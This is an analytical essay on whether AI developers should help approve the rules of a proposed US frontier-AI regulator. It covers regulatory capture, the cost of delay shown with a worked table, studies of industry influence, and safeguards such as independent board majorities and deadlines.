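The American proposals of 2026 would not give AI developers an outright veto. Some would still put developers on the board that drafts safety rules, without settling who could overrule the board. The risk of capture depends partly on the AI industry and partly on the safeguards around the vote.

### Why AI could be worse than the earlier cases

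Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects a self-regulatory body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with more than 3,000 at FINRA. He favours such a body but acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power and that each member would have outsized political influence. A dozen firms can agree on a common position much more easily than 3,000 can, and each has enough at stake to pay people to work on it full time.

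AI developers also hold most of the expertise and control access to the models. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) that outside evaluators see a new model only at the developer's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An independent board member who doubted a developer's safety claim might have no way to check it.

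Much of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. A power company that votes against a winter standard at least loses revenue when its own plants freeze. If criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims are patients who may never have heard of the model. Courts could order the developer to pay, but Thomas points out that a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns. Its managers therefore have too little reason to worry about the largest losses.

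Rules for AI also become outdated quickly. Thomas thinks a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4, and he expects such gaps to widen. The time it takes to win the industry's consent therefore matters more than it did in the potteries or on oil rigs.

### When delay alone does the damage

In the strictness example, an industry veto lowered a single rule from 8 to 4. A veto can also do harm even if the industry never weakens a rule. Suppose a rule of 4 is right today, and the strictness needed rises by one point a year as models become more capable. The agency starts its first revision after a year and sets each revision at the strictness needed on the day that revision starts.

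Acting alone, the agency finishes a revision in one year and immediately begins the next. If it needs the industry's consent, each revision takes three years, even though the industry always eventually accepts the agency's text unchanged.

| Year | Strictness needed | Rule if the agency acts alone | Rule if the industry must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
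| 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

By year 6, the agency acting alone is one point behind, and the agency that needs consent is five points behind. A researcher who compared the second agency's drafts with its final rules would find no difference and might conclude that the industry had done no harm.

The shortfall averages 1.5*rL*, where *r* is the yearly rise in the strictness needed and *L* is the number of years a revision takes. A rule is *L* years out of date when it takes effect and stays in force for another *L* years, so the shortfall grows from *rL* to 2*rL* before the next rule replaces it. If *r* is 1, the average shortfall is 1.5 points for one-year revisions and 4.5 points for three-year ones.

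The formula applies to any slow procedure, including a public one. OSHA didn't need the grain industry's consent to limit grain dust, but it still took ten years, and an industry body that finished in one year would have done better. Thomas expects a private AI body to be quick because minor changes, such as updates to its tests, could take effect immediately unless the supervisor suspended them. An agency could also make each rule as strict as it expects to need later, but it would then have to defend a forecast of AI progress.

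In this model, a consent requirement is harmful only if it causes delay. NERC's experience suggests that it can. Its revised physical security standard went through four ballots over almost two years.

### What studies of AI firms' influence have found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Most were American. They worked in or around Congress, at universities, or for think tanks and advocacy groups, and none was then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models.

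Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, which means steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Most experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, but did not think it had happened yet.

No interviewee thought that companies were then seeking capture through the design of regulatory institutions. That finding is now dated, because developers openly try to influence the regulator's design. By July 2026, Google and the head of its AI laboratory had each published a plan for a new institution, and OpenAI had published a plan to strengthen an existing one. Publishing a plan is not evidence of an intention to capture the regulator.

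Later studies have used documents instead of interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. One mechanism covers consortia that set standards without other interested parties, and such consortia are close to a developer body.

The total is weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure its extent. Researchers had chosen 25 of the articles because they concerned the subject. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, so the choice of articles strongly affected the total.

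The labels also required judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion. The definition of capture is broad enough to include breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but does not by itself change a regulation.

The evidence from formal consultations is different. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether businesses were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand.

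Tran and colleagues found little sign of it. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. But the business category covers every kind of business, not just AI developers, and the researchers could not tell what effect the citations had on officials. Citation counts also leave out the evidence that matters most to a safety regulator, such as a developer's unpublished test results.

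These studies do not test an approval right directly, but they help to show what it would change. Developers can already influence policy in many ways, but in an open consultation they must persuade an official who also hears from universities and campaigners with plenty of their own evidence. A blocking vote would let developers stop a rule without persuading anyone.

### The arguments for giving developers a role

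#### Staff and money

Federal salary limits and hiring rules make it hard for an agency to compete for people who understand frontier models. Thomas proposes funding a private body with industry fees so that it could pay market wages. FINRA's fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, also describes a gap in pay and expertise, but warns that public accountability suffers if private companies become the only judges of what a regulator needs to know. It notes that borrowing staff from industry builds expertise but raises concerns about people moving back and forth between industry and the regulator.

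The shortage is a good reason to charge developers fees and borrow their engineers, but a weak reason to give them votes, since Congress could also let a public agency charge fees and pay higher salaries.

Fees also pose a danger. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers who fund their own evaluators with companies that pay credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gives low ratings risks losing customers to a more generous rival.

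The comparison applies best to plans that let each developer choose its auditor, such as Google's plan or the FRONTIER Act's system of licensed verifiers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper in favour of competing private regulators, acknowledges a similar risk that regulators who sell their services to AI companies may help them cheat on the government's goals. A single compulsory body would not have this problem in the same form, because a developer that disliked its decisions could not go elsewhere.

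Even without competition, a regulator may be lenient with the firms that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a former head of enforcement at FINRA says its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but did not label any in the first year. A consulting firm that works for securities lawyers identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have been labeled. These complaints are about enforcement, so a stronger power to edit FINRA's rules would not address them.

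#### Presidential control

A public agency with expert, well-paid staff may still give way to the president. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC. Her challenge reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned whether Congress could protect the leaders of such agencies from dismissal. Thomas assumes it cannot, so he relies more on independent governors than on the supervisor.

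CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department, shows how unstable a public body can be. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

A private board would give some protection from such changes, but a mandatory rule would still need approval from a supervisor whose head the president could dismiss. A president who wanted weaker rules could have the supervisor reject every strict draft. If Congress wants a board that the White House cannot easily control, it can fill the board with independent governors and give developers no votes.

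#### Improvised decisions about releases

In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball say that the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 together created a de facto licensing scheme. Congress had never set out which dangers would justify such steps or how a company could challenge them.

Developers can reasonably complain about unpredictable demands, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, thought an industry-funded body would be better than direct government regulation. But ARI, responding to the same events, wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a dangerous model, with the government making the final decision. Written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would address the developers' complaint without requiring their consent.

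#### Rivals who watch one another

Thomas's best argument is that a compulsory body could bind all the leading developers at once. A company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Anthropic, for example, dropped a safety commitment and said that keeping it unilaterally made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under shared rules, each developer would have a reason to report rivals that broke them.

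ARI instead blames the lack of an outside standard. It says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. The two explanations are compatible, and both support compulsory rules. Neither shows that developers must help approve those rules, since a law or agency rule would bind every competitor in the same way.

Rivals do not always police one another either. The Nasdaq dealers competed for the same customers but still kept their spreads wide. AI developers might report each other's breaches but still agree that an expensive new test was premature. Thomas answers that the public and the supervisor can watch a dozen companies more easily than thousands of brokers. That is true of the companies' conduct, but less so of their private talks about a draft rule.

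Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, wanted Hassabis's plan to include a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Until testing is compulsory, developers can decline it.

#### Other interests

Groups other than developers might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and universities. These groups could press a central public regulator to protect their jobs, even if that meant restricting useful products.

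This is a fair warning against assuming that a public agency will serve the public. But giving developers a vote would add another biased interest, and the two would not necessarily balance each other. Together they might produce a rule that protected an established profession from new AI products and established developers from new competitors.

### What each safeguard would fix

An independent majority would stop developers from adopting rules on their own, but a narrow one could still leave them close to a veto. If a board has twelve independent governors and ten from industry, and a rule needs a majority of all 22 seats, the industry governors can together block any rule that even one independent doesn't support. Thomas would give the independents a lead of two or three seats. With a lead of three, 13 to ten, a rule opposed by every industry governor could still pass if one independent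 opposed it, but not if two did. With 14 independents and eight industry governors, it could pass even if two independents opposed it.

The public majority must also remain independent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from the public's priorities. A more direct danger is that the body asks its supervisor to let it end the majority, as FINRA did in November 2026. Congress could prevent such a request by writing the majority into law.

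A supervisor's power to amend rules addresses a different failure, in which a draft is too weak or never arrives. It works only if someone at the supervising agency understands the subject well enough to write a better text and wants to do so. The earlier bargaining model showed that a backstop loses its effect when it is too burdensome to use, as it would be for an agency that keeps losing its director. A supervisor can also use the power to weaken a rule as easily as to strengthen it.

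Deadlines address delay. In the example of rising strictness, a deadline that cut each revision from three years to one would reduce the average shortfall from 4.5 points to 1.5. What happens when the deadline passes matters more than its length. Developers can wait if the old rule stays in force, but they lose their influence over the text if the supervisor's own draft takes effect instead. Voters did not approve the cold-weather standard despite FERC's deadline, and it reached FERC only because NERC's board could bypass them.

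A backstop of this kind requires a finished draft before the deadline, so the supervisor must pay for work it may never use. The CPSC lost its window-cord rule in court partly because it gave manufacturers too little time, and a rushed AI rule could fail for similar reasons.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose separate funding so that no AI company's money influences the specifications that define what counts as "safe" or "tested". Industry would instead pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. This would remove one obvious conflict of interest, but the specifications would still need funding. If Congress provides it, developers can lobby over the annual budget. Independent academics may also hope for research grants or jobs from the companies.

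Industry could gain influence by paying for the test equipment. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies choose convenient measures of harm and so decide which harms regulators notice. If industry built good tools for measuring cyberattacks and poor ones for measuring manipulation, even an impartial committee would find it easier to write strict rules about cyberattacks.

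Publishing drafts and votes would make bargains harder to hide and help researchers detect capture. NERC's published ballots, for example, show how far each version of a standard fell short of approval. Outsiders could also object before a rule was final, but they would not see what developers and staff had agreed before the first draft. Nor does a right to comment guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments accompanied no change in the binding text.

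AI regulators would have to keep more secrets than most regulators. A report that explains how a model helps to make a weapon, or how to break into a developer's systems, could do harm if published in full. The people who proposed the council expect foreign spies to target any body with early access to every leading model. The council could still publish each governor's vote and the reasons for a rule while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

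Seats for affected outsiders would give a voice to people who bear the harm but do not pay the fees. The seats could go to hospitals and banks exposed to cyberattacks, and to workers and consumers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards.

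Choosing the representatives is difficult because almost everyone could be affected. A bank may want protection from AI-assisted fraud but also want cheap AI models for its own business. The representatives would need paid technical staff and access to the models, or they would depend on developers to explain the drafts. Their votes would change little if developers could still block a rule on their own. Consumer and worker groups already receive funding to attend European standard-setting, but they have no vote.

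### Rules too strict for newcomers

The safeguards above deal mainly with rules that are too weak or too late. Established developers might instead favour strict rules that keep newcomers out, the danger that Stigler and Peltzman described. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, adds that campaigners who sincerely fear a new technology can unintentionally help these firms. In its account, lawmakers who know little about the technology focus on its possible harms, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules.

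Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes this as a reason to avoid special rules for new technologies altogether. He expects large technology companies to shape any rules that Congress writes for them, so he would rely instead on general laws against fraud, negligence and other wrongs, which are harder for one industry to rewrite. But these laws mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is too late for the catastrophes that frontier rules are supposed to prevent.

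Others doubt that AI developers need regulation to keep competitors out. Only three experts in Wei and colleagues' study discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. Thomas agrees that compliance costs would add little to the billions a frontier developer must already spend on computing.

That argument is convincing for a newcomer with a similar budget, but less so for one that finds a cheaper way to build a model. Suppose compliance costs $50 million. A developer that spends $5 billion on a model pays an extra 1 per cent, while a developer that spends $100 million pays an extra 50 per cent. If the cheaper model is just as dangerous, the strict rule may be justified. If it is much less dangerous, the rule mainly protects the larger company.

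An independent majority might not notice the difference, because governors chosen for their interest in safety could welcome a strict rule no matter who proposed it. Thomas would let the supervisor decide which companies the rules cover, and he expects newcomers and their investors to use the public comment period to expose unfair rules. As a further precaution in electricity, Congress provided that FERC need not defer to NERC on competition.
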